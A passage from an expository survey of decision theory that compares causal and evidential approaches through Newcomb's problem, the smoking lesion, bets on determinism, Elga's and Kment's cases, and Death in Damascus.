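| Credence that it will take one box | f | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | $892,000 | $893,000 |

An agent that becomes convinced it will take both boxes stops expecting the million, but it has no reason to change its mind, because taking both still beats taking one by the same amount. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, supports this with a hypothetical friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both. The agent already knows this, so it can take both boxes without consulting her.

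The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had earlier given a formula that uses conditionals. It weights each outcome O by the probability that O would result if the agent did A:

U(A) = Σ P(if the agent did A, O would result) × V(O), summed over every O

This formula gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem, because the probability that the agent would find the million if it took one box is the probability that the million is there. But the formula assumes that there is always a fact about what would result. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow shows what goes wrong without such a fact, using a $1 bet on a coin toss that costs $100 to take. Suppose it is false that the coin would land heads if you took the bet, and also false that it would land tails. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so the bet's value under the formula is zero and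 taking it is permissible, although you would lose at least $99. Lewis's dependency hypotheses avoid this by specifying the *chance* of each outcome. Gallow proves that the two formulas agree whenever each act has a definite outcome.

Pearl's version needs a causal graph. It leaves out the factor for the act, as in the earlier brain-scan calculation. The general formula, for an agent that sets its act to *a*, is the *truncated factorisation*:

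P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(a)) = product of P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ), over every variable except the act

The graph specifies what the act can influence. Lewis's formula does not require a graph, but the agent must judge which propositions are dependency hypotheses.

All three formulas concern what would happen if the agent acted, which can differ from what the act would cause. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives an example in which you and Mary each have a button. The first press of either button will cause the world to improve tomorrow, and later presses do nothing. You know that Mary will press hers tonight. If you press first, you will cause the improvement, but it would have happened anyway, so you have no reason to press unless you want the credit.

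### Observed choices and forced choices

Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, handles ordinary influence differently, by adding a step to Savage's theory. His example has three variables: a man's ability, his education and his lifetime earnings. The decision maker first chooses a policy, which for each variable either sets its value or leaves it to nature. She then chooses a Savage act, in effect a bet, on the variables she left to nature.

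The extra step separates two situations that Savage's theory treats as the same. Suppose Alex is offered a bet that pays $1 if Mr Kane earns more than $100,000 a year and loses $1 otherwise. If she has seen him get a degree by his own efforts, the degree is evidence of his ability, which also affects his earnings. If she has forced him to get one regardless of his wishes and talents, the degree is not evidence of his ability. She might reasonably take the bet in the first situation and refuse it in the second.

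Schenone defines causation by comparing policies. Education causes earnings if the decision maker's beliefs about earnings differ between two policies that force different levels of education, hold ability at the same level and leave earnings free. Pearl starts with a causal graph, whereas Schenone proves that if the decision maker's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one causal graph represents them. The axioms require, roughly, that the variables be logically independent and that the causes of a variable be the closest sources of information about it. Calculating causal effects from correlations alone requires a further axiom.

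The student's problem fits this model. A policy that makes her study leads to a credence of 0.9 that she will pass, and a policy that stops her from studying leads to 0.2. Savage's independence assumption still holds at the second step, because betting on the exam does not affect the result. In Newcomb's problem, forcing the agent to take one box leads to the same beliefs about the money as forcing it to take both, so the act does not cause the money to be there.

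However, Alex chooses for someone else, whereas in Newcomb's problem the predictor has forecast the chooser's own choice. An evidential decision theorist can accept Schenone's theorems about forced choices but deny that an agent forces its own act in this sense. The model makes the causal theorist's assumption precise but does not give the evidential theorist a reason to adopt it.

### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

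People who take one box leave with much more money on average than people who take both. Nobody disputes this, and two-boxers can predict it. One-boxers argue that if two-boxing were the smart choice, two-boxers wouldn't end up poorer.

Lewis answers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a million to turn down. The predictor had reserved the riches for people it expected to be irrational. He describes their irrationality as "richly pre-rewarded", since the money was in place before the choice, which did nothing to earn it. The textbook chapter compares this to air travel. People who fly business class are richer on average than those who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket does not make anyone rich.

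Lewis admitted that this reply would not convince a one-boxer. He wondered whether both sides had to accept that a good enough predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turned out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor that leaves the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards. If taking one box were irrational, it would be strong evidence of a million, which would make it rational by those standards. If taking both were irrational, the same reasoning would make that rational. If neither were irrational, the predictor would never leave the million, so taking both would be better by $1,000 and taking one would be irrational after all. Every case leads to a contradiction. Lewis called the result a standoff, since one-boxers can consistently deny that a predictor could openly reward what they regard as irrational, and can go on treating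 their wealth as a sign that they are right.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, tries to settle the dispute by asking when wealth is a sign of good choices. In his Bluecomb case, the opaque box contains the million if an observer judged that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind every time. The difference in wealth reflects their opportunities rather than the quality of their decisions. Wells thinks the same is true in Newcomb's problem if the predictor looks for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have.

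A one-boxer can reply that Blue already knows the colour of his eyes, so his choice gives him no new evidence about what is in the box. As Wells points out, an evidential decision theorist would therefore also take both boxes in Bluecomb. In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know what the scan found, and its choice is evidence about the result. Wells also measures opportunity by dependency hypotheses, which are the states that causal decision theory uses. Someone who doubts that those states should guide the choice may also doubt that they are the right way to judge whether a comparison is fair.

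Wells then constructs a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free, which yields $1,000 on average, or pay $3,000 for it, which loses $2,000 on average. Paying looks absurd, but there is also a predictor, which forecasts whether the agent will pay and then sets a light:

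| | Predicts taking it free | Predicts paying |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in box | light on | coin toss |
| Bill in box | coin toss | light off |

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose the predictor is never wrong and Eva, an evidential decision theorist, sees the light on. Paying $3,000 for the box would be evidence that the predictor predicted that she would pay, and with that prediction the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying for the box therefore has a certain gain of $3,000, while taking it free has a one-in-three chance of the bill and an expected gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, paying for the box has an expected loss of about $3,667 and taking it free has a certain loss of $4,000. Eva would therefore pay for the box whether the light is on or off. Since she can foresee this, she pays $2,000 to avoid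 looking and then takes the box free, for an average loss of $1,000. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box free either way, and gains $1,000 on average.

The coin gives both agents the same chance of the cheque, so the causal theorist can now ask why Eva isn't rich. One-boxers therefore cannot simply say that the better theory is the one whose followers end up with more money, although this does not prove that two-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem.

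One-boxers could say that an act is rational if people who perform it do best on average. As Wells notes, this restates the evidential formula, which causal theorists already reject. One-boxers therefore have a consistent position, but their greater wealth gives them no independent argument for it. *Richness and rationality* (2018) likewise argues that the appeal to wealth leaves the debate unresolved. Causal theorists can concede that anyone who expects to meet the predictor should, if possible, turn herself into a one-boxer beforehand, because doing so would cause the predictor to leave the million. They would still call her later choice of one box irrational.

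### A bet on the past

Determinism makes it harder to say what an act does not influence. In a deterministic world, the complete state of the world yesterday and the laws of nature together necessitate everything the agent does today. If an agent keeps its arm down, then had it raised its arm, either yesterday's state or the laws would have had to be different.

In Lewis's theory of conditionals, we work out what would have happened if the agent had raised its arm by keeping the past as it was until just before the act and then allowing a small "miracle", an event that breaks the actual laws. This lets a two-boxer who believes in determinism say that the box would have had the same contents if she had chosen differently. Other philosophers keep the laws and let the past vary, perhaps only in microscopic detail.

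The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets that exploit this choice. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes one case in which a man offers two bets on a proposition P written on a slip of paper in his pocket. In Kment's version, the agent accepts the first bet by raising its arm and the second by keeping it down. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world and the actual laws together necessitate keeping the arm down.

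| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | win $1 | lose $10 |

P concerns only the past and the laws, which the agent cannot influence. If the agent's credence in P is c, the causal formula, with Lewis's conditionals, gives 11c − 1 for raising the arm and 11c − 10 for keeping it down. Raising the arm is $9 better whatever c is, for the same reason that taking both boxes is always $1,000 better. But an agent that is certain of determinism knows that P is true exactly when it keeps its arm down. It therefore knows that it will lose $1 if it raises its arm and win $1 if it does not, yet the formula still favors raising the arm.

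Letting the past vary instead gives the right answer here, but Kment constructs a similar bet where that rule also recommends a sure loss. Gallow proposes a theory on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different if the agent had chosen differently, though Wolfgang Schwarz is not convinced that it works.

### Elga's two cases

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a very wide class of rules for holding things fixed cannot avoid these results. Evidential and causal theories both evaluate an act using the agent's credences on the *supposition* that the agent performs the act. Evidential theorists suppose an act by conditioning on it, and causal theorists by other methods, such as treating it as an intervention. Elga's proof assumes only that supposing an act turns the agent's credences into new probabilities that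 give the act probability 1.

An agent can raise its hand or keep it down. Let D be the proposition that a certain deterministic theory gives the exact laws of nature. The agent is more than 50% confident in D. Let H be the proposition that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state that, under the laws in D, leads to the agent raising its hand now.

In the first case, *Betting on the laws*, the agent bets on D by raising its hand, or against D at the same stakes by keeping it down. It seems obvious that the agent should raise its hand, since it thinks D is probably true and its bet doesn't affect the laws.

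In the second case, *Newcomb on the past*, the agent gets a large prize if H is true and a small prize for keeping its hand down. The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the full box. The state of the world in 1900 is even further beyond the agent's influence than the contents of a box, so a two-boxer should say that the agent ought to keep its hand down.

The probabilities on each supposition are:

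| Supposition | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark impossible combinations. For example, if H and D are both true, the agent raises its hand.

To favour raising the hand in the first case, D must be more probable on the supposition of raising it than not-D is on the supposition of keeping it down. So a must be greater than d + f. To favour keeping it down in the second case, however large the main prize is, H must be no more probable on the supposition of raising the hand than on the supposition of keeping it down. So a + b can't be greater than d. But then:

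a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a

No theory of this kind can get every case right by the causal theorist's own standards. Evidential decision theory recommends the sensible bet but not two-boxing. Causal theories that use Lewis's miracles recommend two-boxing but cannot justify the sensible bet.

Elga also shows that an agent cannot treat the past and the laws as both independent of its act if it gives a deterministic theory a probability above one half. Suppose the agent's credences in H and D stay the same whichever act it supposes. If it raises its hand, D implies H, so H must be at least as probable as D. If it keeps its hand down, H and D cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. D therefore has a probability of at most one half.

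A causal theorist has several possible replies, each with a drawback. She could say that the agent does have some influence over the laws, or accept one-boxing when the prize depends on the distant past. She could hold the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when betting on the past, but she would then need a rule for bets that involve both. She could also deny that these are genuine decisions. Williamson and Sandgren explore this option for bets on the laws in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, and James Joyce takes a similar view of bets on the past. He holds that if D is true, one of the two acts is impossible, so the agent should consider only the possibilities in which D is false.

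Kment tests Joyce's idea with a bet on determinism. Backing determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Backing indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 otherwise. Someone who is almost certain of determinism, but ignores the possibilities in which it is true, would back indeterminism and risk $1,000,000 to win $1.

### Fusco: credences that move with the prizes

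Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* accepts Elga's algebra but denies that an agent must use the same credences in both cases. While it deliberates, the agent forms an expectation about what it will do. The prizes affect this expectation, which affects the agent's beliefs about anything correlated with the act.

She illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very accurate predictor left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that she would go. At first she is 75% confident that she will stay, and so about 75% confident that the money is in Hoboken. Staying is then worth $7.50 to her and going is worth $3.75. As she settles on staying, its value rises towards $10. If she set off for Secaucus instead, she would become more confident that the money was there, and the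 value of going would rise towards $15.

Now suppose she faces a different predictor, which put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay. Whatever it predicted, $5 is also waiting for her in Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, so a causal decision theorist takes the bus. She can start both problems with the same credences and end up with opposite beliefs about the prediction.

Fusco thinks the same thing happens in Elga's cases. When betting on the laws, the agent can become confident that it will raise its hand, and therefore that H is true. In *Newcomb on the past*, it becomes confident that it will keep its hand down, and therefore that H is false. The letters in Elga's table then stand for different numbers in the two cases, so the contradiction disappears.

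This defence keeps the independence assumption within each calculation. At any moment, supposing an act doesn't change the agent's credences about matters it can't influence. Those credences can change only when the agent's expectation about its own act changes. An agent that deliberates this way must have credences about the acts it is choosing between, which Spohn's principle of no probabilities for acts rules out.

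The theory can also permit more than one answer. Under the philosopher Brian Skyrms's rules of deliberation, the woman in the first example moves towards whichever act currently looks better than average, so she stays in Hoboken for $10. Fusco would also allow, but not require, her to go to Secaucus for $15, because going will look best once she is on her way.

More seriously, Elga's independence result still applies, because it concerns a single set of credences. Fusco's agent can handle each of Elga's cases separately because each prize depends on only one of H and D. If the agent faces both bets at once, the payoffs depend on both H and D. Fusco describes the combined bet as a trade-off between the small prize for keeping the hand down and the prize for a correct bet on D, in which the agent pursues whichever is larger. That seems to treat both H and D as independent of the act, which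 no single supposition can do. Fusco takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that the agent can decide without knowing.

### Kment: only compatible acts

Kment changes the rule for evaluating acts. Under his principle, Fixity, an agent that is certain of a fact its decision does not affect must remain certain of that fact when it supposes any of its acts. Fixity covers both the past and the laws. Lewis's miracles violate it because they require an agent that is certain of determinism to consider what would happen if the laws broke down.

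The agent instead evaluates each act by assuming it is compatible with all the facts the agent's decision does not affect. In Ahmed's bet, raising the arm is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, so raising it has a value of −$1. Keeping the arm down is compatible with them only if P is true, so keeping it down has a value of $1, and the agent does that.

The result is a mixture of the two decision theories. If the agent is certain that unaffected facts determine its act, then learning that an act is compatible with them is the same as learning that it will perform the act, and Kment's rule agrees with evidential decision theory. If it is certain that they do not, both acts are compatible with them, and the rule agrees with causal decision theory. For an agent in Newcomb's problem that begins with a credence of 0.5 that the box is full, the utilities are:

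| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that its act is determined | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Certain that its act is not determined | $500,000 | $501,000 |

An agent between these extremes takes a weighted average.

Kment sometimes disagrees with Ahmed about bets on the laws. Suppose someone has 60% credence that a deterministic theory is true and will make her deny it, 10% that it is true and will make her affirm it, and 30% that it is false and both acts are open to her. She is therefore 70% confident in the theory. But she can affirm it only in the last two cases, and given that one of them holds, the theory has a probability of 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. She can deny it only in the first and third cases, and given that one of those holds, her denial has a probability of 0.3/0.9, or one third, of being true. Kment concludes that she should deny the theory, and finds this plausible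 on reflection. Many readers will think it odd to bet against a theory that is probably true and that the bet does not affect.

Kment therefore keeps only part of the independence assumption. When the agent imagines performing an act, the facts it does not affect stay fixed. But a state's weight can differ between acts, because different acts are compatible with different pasts. The dominance argument for taking both boxes needs each state to have the same weight for every act, so Kment restricts it to cases where each state is equally probable whichever act we assume to be possible.

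One objection is that this makes the advice change abruptly. Suppose the agent gradually becomes convinced that the past gives one of its acts a 99% chance, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. Taking both boxes stays $1,000 better throughout. Once the agent is certain that the past settles its act, taking one box becomes $979,000 better. Kment replies that the agent's credences also jump at that point, if it assesses each act on the assumption that the act is possible. This explains the source of the jump, but it relies on the method that the objection challenges.

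The mixture also strongly favours taking one box. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to choose either act, and trusts the predictor to be 99% accurate whether or not its act is determined. By Kment's formula, it should take one box if its credence that the past and the laws determine its act exceeds about 0.2%, and both boxes if its credence is lower.

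## Evidential decision theory: using the correlation without a causal reading

Evidential decision theory drops the independence assumption. An agent that follows it judges each act only by how good it would be to learn that it had performed that act. The agent does not have to work out what would stay fixed if it acted differently, a question that determinism makes hard for causal decision theory.

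Evidential decision theory can favor an act that is evidence of a good outcome but does nothing to bring it about. Several philosophers have replied that an agent that reflects carefully will stop treating its act as evidence about things it cannot influence. However, their replies make the states independent of the act again.

### Jeffrey's formula

Richard Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In Savage's framework, only states have probabilities. Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, so the agent can have a credence in any of them, including the proposition that it will take one box. (Spohn's principle of no probabilities for acts forbids this.) The value of an act A is:

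V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(S and A), summed over every state S

D(S and A) measures how desirable it would be for S and A both to be true. This formula gave the earlier values of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer however the agent divides up the states. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) contrasts this advantage with the restrictions on many causal theories. Savage's formula ranked the options in opposite orders for the two tables of Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey's gives each option the same value in both tables, because splitting a column splits its conditional probability and leaves the average unchanged. The student's first repair, which kept her original columns, also used Jeffrey's formula.

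The formula also doesn't need a causal model. P(S | A) is the agent's credence in S and A together, divided by its credence in A. The agent can calculate this without knowing whether A causes S, S causes A or something else causes both. But the ratio is undefined when the credence in A is zero. If an agent is already certain that it will take both boxes, the expected value of taking only one is therefore undefined.

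Since the evidential theory differs from Lewis's only in using P(K | A) where his formula has P(K), the two can disagree only if the act is evidence about something it does not influence. The argument for using P(K | A) is that someone who wants to know how well off she would be after an act should consider only the possibilities in which she performs it, and P(K | A) is the probability of K among those possibilities. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, calls it a truism that we should choose the option we expect to leave us better off. He thinks causal theorists should explain better than they usually do why they depart from it.

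### The smoking lesion

The standard objection uses a medical example with the same structure as Cheryl's banana. Smoking does cause cancer, but suppose that it did not, and that the correlation between them came entirely from a lesion that disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer. The following figures for 1,000 people are invented for illustration:

| | Smoke | Do not smoke | Cancer rate, smoking or not |
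|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 240 | 60 | 50% |
| No lesion | 160 | 540 | 10% |

Of the 400 smokers, 240 (60%) have the lesion. Of the 600 non-smokers, 60 (10%) have it. The risk of cancer is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34% for smokers and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14% for non-smokers.

Suppose someone values smoking at 5 and cancer at −100. Jeffrey's formula gives 5 − 34 = −29 for smoking and −14 for abstaining, so she should abstain. Yet smoking would be 5 better for her whether or not she has the lesion. A causal decision theorist uses the overall cancer rate of 22% for both acts, which gives −17 for smoking and −22 for abstaining.

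Abstaining is good news, since it lowers her credence that she has the lesion from 30% to 10%. But it prevents nothing, because if she has the lesion, she will still have it after abstaining. Lewis compared this to "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news". *Egan and Agents* points out that such medical cases allow a more confident verdict than Newcomb's original problem, and most people find it silly to give up a harmless pleasure for a good sign.

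Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis's charge but think Newcomb's problem is a poor way to establish it, because an agent can have other reasons for taking one box. They offer a case in which the agent gets only good news. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First he goes through two rounds, with his memory erased in between. In each round a light flashes green or red, with a 90% chance of matching the coin (green for heads, red for tails). Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. He now sees red, and he is certain he will make the same choice every time he does.

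If John does not pay, his credence in torture is 0.9. If he pays, he might be in the second round, having seen green in the first. One green and one red light would cancel out and leave the chance of torture at 0.5. His credence in torture given that he pays is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9. According to evidential decision theory, he should pay, even though paying only makes the light less informative.

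Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the example depends on a disputed view about how people should form beliefs when they don't know which round they are in. On one rival view, paying does not lower John's credence in torture.

Ignoring what an act is evidence for can also be a mistake. In the philosopher Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, which *Egan and Agents* discusses, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and thinks he is probably not one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Given his present credence that he is a psychopath, causal decision theory recommends pressing. Evidential decision theory recommends not pressing, because pressing would be strong evidence that he is about to kill himself. Most people agree with the evidential theory here, so an evidential theorist would like to keep the formula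 and find another way to avoid the silly advice about smoking.

### Eells: noticing the desire

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational smoker would not use the figures of 60% and 10%, because she knows something about herself that they leave out. Suppose that the lesion works by producing a craving, and that the 1,000 people divide up as follows:

| | Smoke | Do not smoke |
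|---|---|---|
| Craving, lesion | 240 | 60 |
| Craving, no lesion | 160 | 40 |
| No craving, no lesion | 0 | 500 |

The totals are the same as before, but among people with the craving, 60% of the smokers (240 of 400) and 60% of the non-smokers (60 of 100) have the lesion. Someone who has noticed her craving therefore already knows that she has a 60% chance of having the lesion, whether or not she smokes. Her risk of cancer is 34% either way, so Jeffrey's formula now gives −29 for smoking and −34 for abstaining. The craving *screens off* the lesion from the act, which means that once she knows about the craving, her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

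A recognisable feeling of this sort is known as a "tickle", and there may not always be one. Eells claimed that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, a "metatickle", which is a proposition T describing its own beliefs and desires. Khan sets out the argument in steps. Suppose that a common cause can affect a rational agent's act only by affecting its beliefs and desires. Once T specifies these, the presence of the common cause makes no further difference to the probability of the act:

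P(A | T and cause) = P(A | T and no cause)

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so, given T, the act is no evidence about the cause. And since the act is correlated with the state only through the cause:

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

One might object that the lesion could change how the agent makes decisions without changing its beliefs or desires. Eells thought an agent would regard any such influence as negligible compared with its upbringing, its genetic make-up and whatever else made it rational.

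The same argument applies to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor's scan shows only the agent's beliefs and desires, an agent that knows these gets no further evidence about the scan from its act, so it should take both boxes. Jeffrey came to a similar view without mentioning common causes. He held that an agent acts on the credences it has at the end of deliberation, and should therefore choose the act it expects to rate highest once it has decided.

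This brings back the independence assumption. Savage's formula requires that P(S | A and T) = P(S | T), and an agent that satisfies this condition no longer uses the predictor's record to choose between one box and two. Of the four premises, Eells gives up relevance, as the causal theorists do. Unlike Savage's agent, which has to begin with a suitable table, Eells's agent arrives at independence by learning about itself.

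Jeffrey's formula doesn't mention causation, but the credences that Eells puts into it also depend on causal beliefs. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) describes sophisticated versions of evidential decision theory as imitating the causal theory by conditioning, in effect, on whatever confounds the correlation between act and state. Eells can reply that his agent only conditions on everything it knows, as any Bayesian should. But the agent expects the correlation to vanish because it believes that the lesion acts through its desires, which is a causal belief.

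*Egan and Agents* restores independence more directly. When a feature that matters to the agent is correlated with its acts but causally independent of them, the agent checks whether the evidential calculation would mislead it. If so, it replaces its conditional credences with "fictive" ones that are equal for every act. This gives the right advice about smoking, but the agent has to know which features are causally independent, and it decides using credences it doesn't hold.

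Eells's argument is weakest for agents that do not fully know or control themselves. Suppose that the lesion also weakens willpower, so that 270 of the 300 people with the lesion smoke, but only 130 of the 200 others who have the craving do. The overall numbers of smokers and non-smokers stay the same. Among people with the craving, 67.5% of the smokers now have the lesion, against 30% of the non-smokers. Smoking is again evidence of the lesion, and Jeffrey's formula gives −32 for smoking and −22 for abstaining.

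Lewis accepted Eells's argument that a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational agents, who may be unsure how strong their desires are or may be moved by something other than their desires. The same difficulty arises with a predictor that Stern imagines in *The Chances of Choices*, which considers both the agent's inclination and whether the agent will follow it. Even if the agent knows its inclination, its act is then still evidence about the prediction.

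### Choosing as intervening

Glymour and Meek's proposal does not rely on self-knowledge. They think that causal and evidential theorists share a principle of choice, namely Jeffrey's formula, and disagree only about whether an intervention occurs when someone decides. In the smoking example, an intervention is an extra cause of smoking that overrides the lesion:

intervention → smoking ← lesion → cancer

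By the causal Markov condition, the intervention is uncorrelated with the lesion. As with Cheryl, Jeffrey's formula therefore gives an agent who believes she is intervening the same figures a causal theorist would calculate, here −17 and −22.

The argument now depends on whether choices are interventions. Stern observes that someone facing Newcomb's predictor should doubt that her choice is an intervention, because the predictor has been right about nearly everyone and she has no reason to think she is special. An interventionist can answer that only interventions are genuine choices, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. She should therefore choose as if she were intervening, however unlikely she thinks that is. This resembles Joyce's advice to ignore the possibilities in which determinism is true, and Kment's bet on determinism shows how much an agent can lose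 by following such advice. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern takes a less demanding view of choice. He argues that in some versions of Newcomb's problem the agent should be certain that she cannot intervene, or unsure whether she can, and still has a real decision to make.

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, describes a version of the first kind. Certain factors in the agent fully determine its choice, and the predictor sometimes errs, but only because it reads them imperfectly. No other cause can override these factors, so an intervention is impossible, but the agent still has to decide. He also notes that a random electrical fluctuation in the agent's muscles would count as an intervention in the technical sense, although the agent has no control over it.

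Even an agent that is certain it is intervening may find that its choice is correlated with things it does not affect. Schwarz gives an example based on an earlier observation of Stern's. The agent has equal credence in two hypotheses. On the first, intervening to smoke and getting cancer each have a chance of 0.9. On the second, each has a chance of 0.1. Both hypotheses treat the two events as independent. But if the agent intervenes to smoke, its credence in the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its credence in cancer rises from 0.5 to:

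0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The Markov condition makes the events independent given the chances, but they may still be dependent for someone who is unsure what the chances are.

One remedy is to calculate each act's value under each hypothesis, then average these values, weighted by the agent's current credence in each hypothesis. The credence in cancer then stays at 0.5 for both acts. But this replaces P(K | A) with P(K), so the agent is no longer using Jeffrey's formula. Schwarz at first concluded that this calculation makes interventions unnecessary, but in *IDT again* he reports that Stern persuaded him the matter is less simple than that.

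In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern keeps Jeffrey's formula and adds a condition on choice. *Chance transparency* says that a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance that it will choose each option. Suppose that the agent has credences α₁, α₂, … in several hypotheses about the chances. Each hypothesis gives choice A the same chance c and makes A independent of state S. Then:

P(A | S) = Σ αᵢ × c × Pᵢ(S) / Σ αᵢ × Pᵢ(S) = c

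S and A are therefore not evidence about each other. In Schwarz's example, if the agent were equally likely to intervene to smoke under both hypotheses, its choice would favour neither, and its credence in cancer would stay at 0.5.

Transparency does not help an agent that has news from the future. Stern's example is a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birth weight, and so can a genetic condition that is more dangerous for the baby:

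choice → smoking → low birth weight ← genetic condition

Choosing to smoke would help explain the low weight and make the genetic condition less likely. Jeffrey's formula can therefore recommend smoking even if she finds it unpleasant, although smoking cannot change the baby's genes. She may know all the chances exactly, so transparency does not prevent this result.

For such cases, Stern considers a stronger condition, *chance indifference*, under which a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. The oracle's news would raise the chance of smoking above one half, so a woman who took it at face value would have no genuine choice. Stern suggests she should instead update on the supposition that something other than her choice will make the baby underweight. Her choice then gives her no evidence about the baby's genes.

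Chance indifference is hard to accept, since people's upbringing and character usually make some choices much more likely than others. Stern does not insist on it, and says that anyone who finds these conditions too demanding may have the start of a new argument against the causal theorist's advice.

If we accept these conditions on choice, the agent can use Jeffrey's formula and still decide as a causal theorist would. But the conditions make the agent's act independent of everything the act does not influence, and the agent needs a causal graph to know what those things are. The formula was attractive because it required neither this independence assumption nor a causal graph, and accepting the conditions removes that advantage.

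### Huttegger: deliberating until the correlation disappears

Eells and Jeffrey say little about how an agent acquires the self-knowledge it is supposed to have when deliberation ends. Skyrms modelled this process with two rules. The first rule, as in Fusco's example, moves the agent towards whichever act currently looks better. The second makes the act less informative about the box as the agent becomes certain of what it will do. Let g be the gap between the probability of the million given that the agent takes one box and its probability given that the agent takes both. Taking one box has the higher value as long as g is above 0.001, the same threshold as for q − r.

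Skyrms found that this agent can get stuck before it is certain what it will do. For example, let p be its credence that it will take both boxes, and suppose that g = 0.98 × 4p(1 − p), so that the gap is 0.98 when the agent is undecided and zero when it is certain. Starting from p = 0.5, the agent moves towards taking one box until p is about 0.00026, where g is 0.001 and the two acts have equal value. If p fell further, taking both would look better and p would rise again. The agent is therefore, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", and it remains about 99.97% confident that it will take one box.

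Eells replied that an agent that wants to reach a decision will not stay in this position. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that this desire to reach a decision is a new motive added to evidential decision theory. He instead changes Skyrms's second rule, which made the gap depend on how certain the agent is of its act. In Huttegger's model, the gap closes as the agent learns about its own beliefs and desires, even if the agent remains undecided, and then stays closed.

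Suppose an agent's credence that the box contains the million starts at 0.99 given that it takes one box and 0.01 given that it takes both. At first the agent leans towards taking one box, but the two credences converge. When they differ by less than 0.001, taking both boxes becomes better, and the agent starts to lean that way. It ends up certain that it will take both. Skyrms's stopping point is no longer stable, because a little more self-knowledge moves the agent off it. The agent's final belief about the money depends on the version of the model. In one version it thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and in another it is certain that the box is empty.

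Evidential and causal advice agree if the gap closes. Huttegger's model assumes that it does, on the grounds that deliberation gives the agent information about itself, but he accepts that this assumption can fail. If an agent believes that the predictor knows more about how it decides than the agent can discover by reflection, the gap may stay open and the agent may take one box. With these prizes, even a gap of 0.002 favours taking one box, so self-knowledge has to remove almost all of the correlation for the advice to agree.

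Huttegger thinks such failures are special. He says an agent acts "with integrity" if its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule it endorses. An agent whose gap stays open believes that something else is affecting its choice. He adds that a causal theorist in this position would still take both boxes, but might be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons. But Lewis's point about partly rational agents still applies, because many people know that their habits and moods affect what they do, and they need advice too.

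### Death in Damascus

Khan tests Huttegger's model on a problem from Gibbard and Harper in which neither act is better in every state. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he will look, based on a reliable prediction of where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing costs 1.

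| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99% of the time, Jeffrey's formula gives 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for staying and 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9 for fleeing. Tereza will probably die either way, so she may as well save the cost of the journey.

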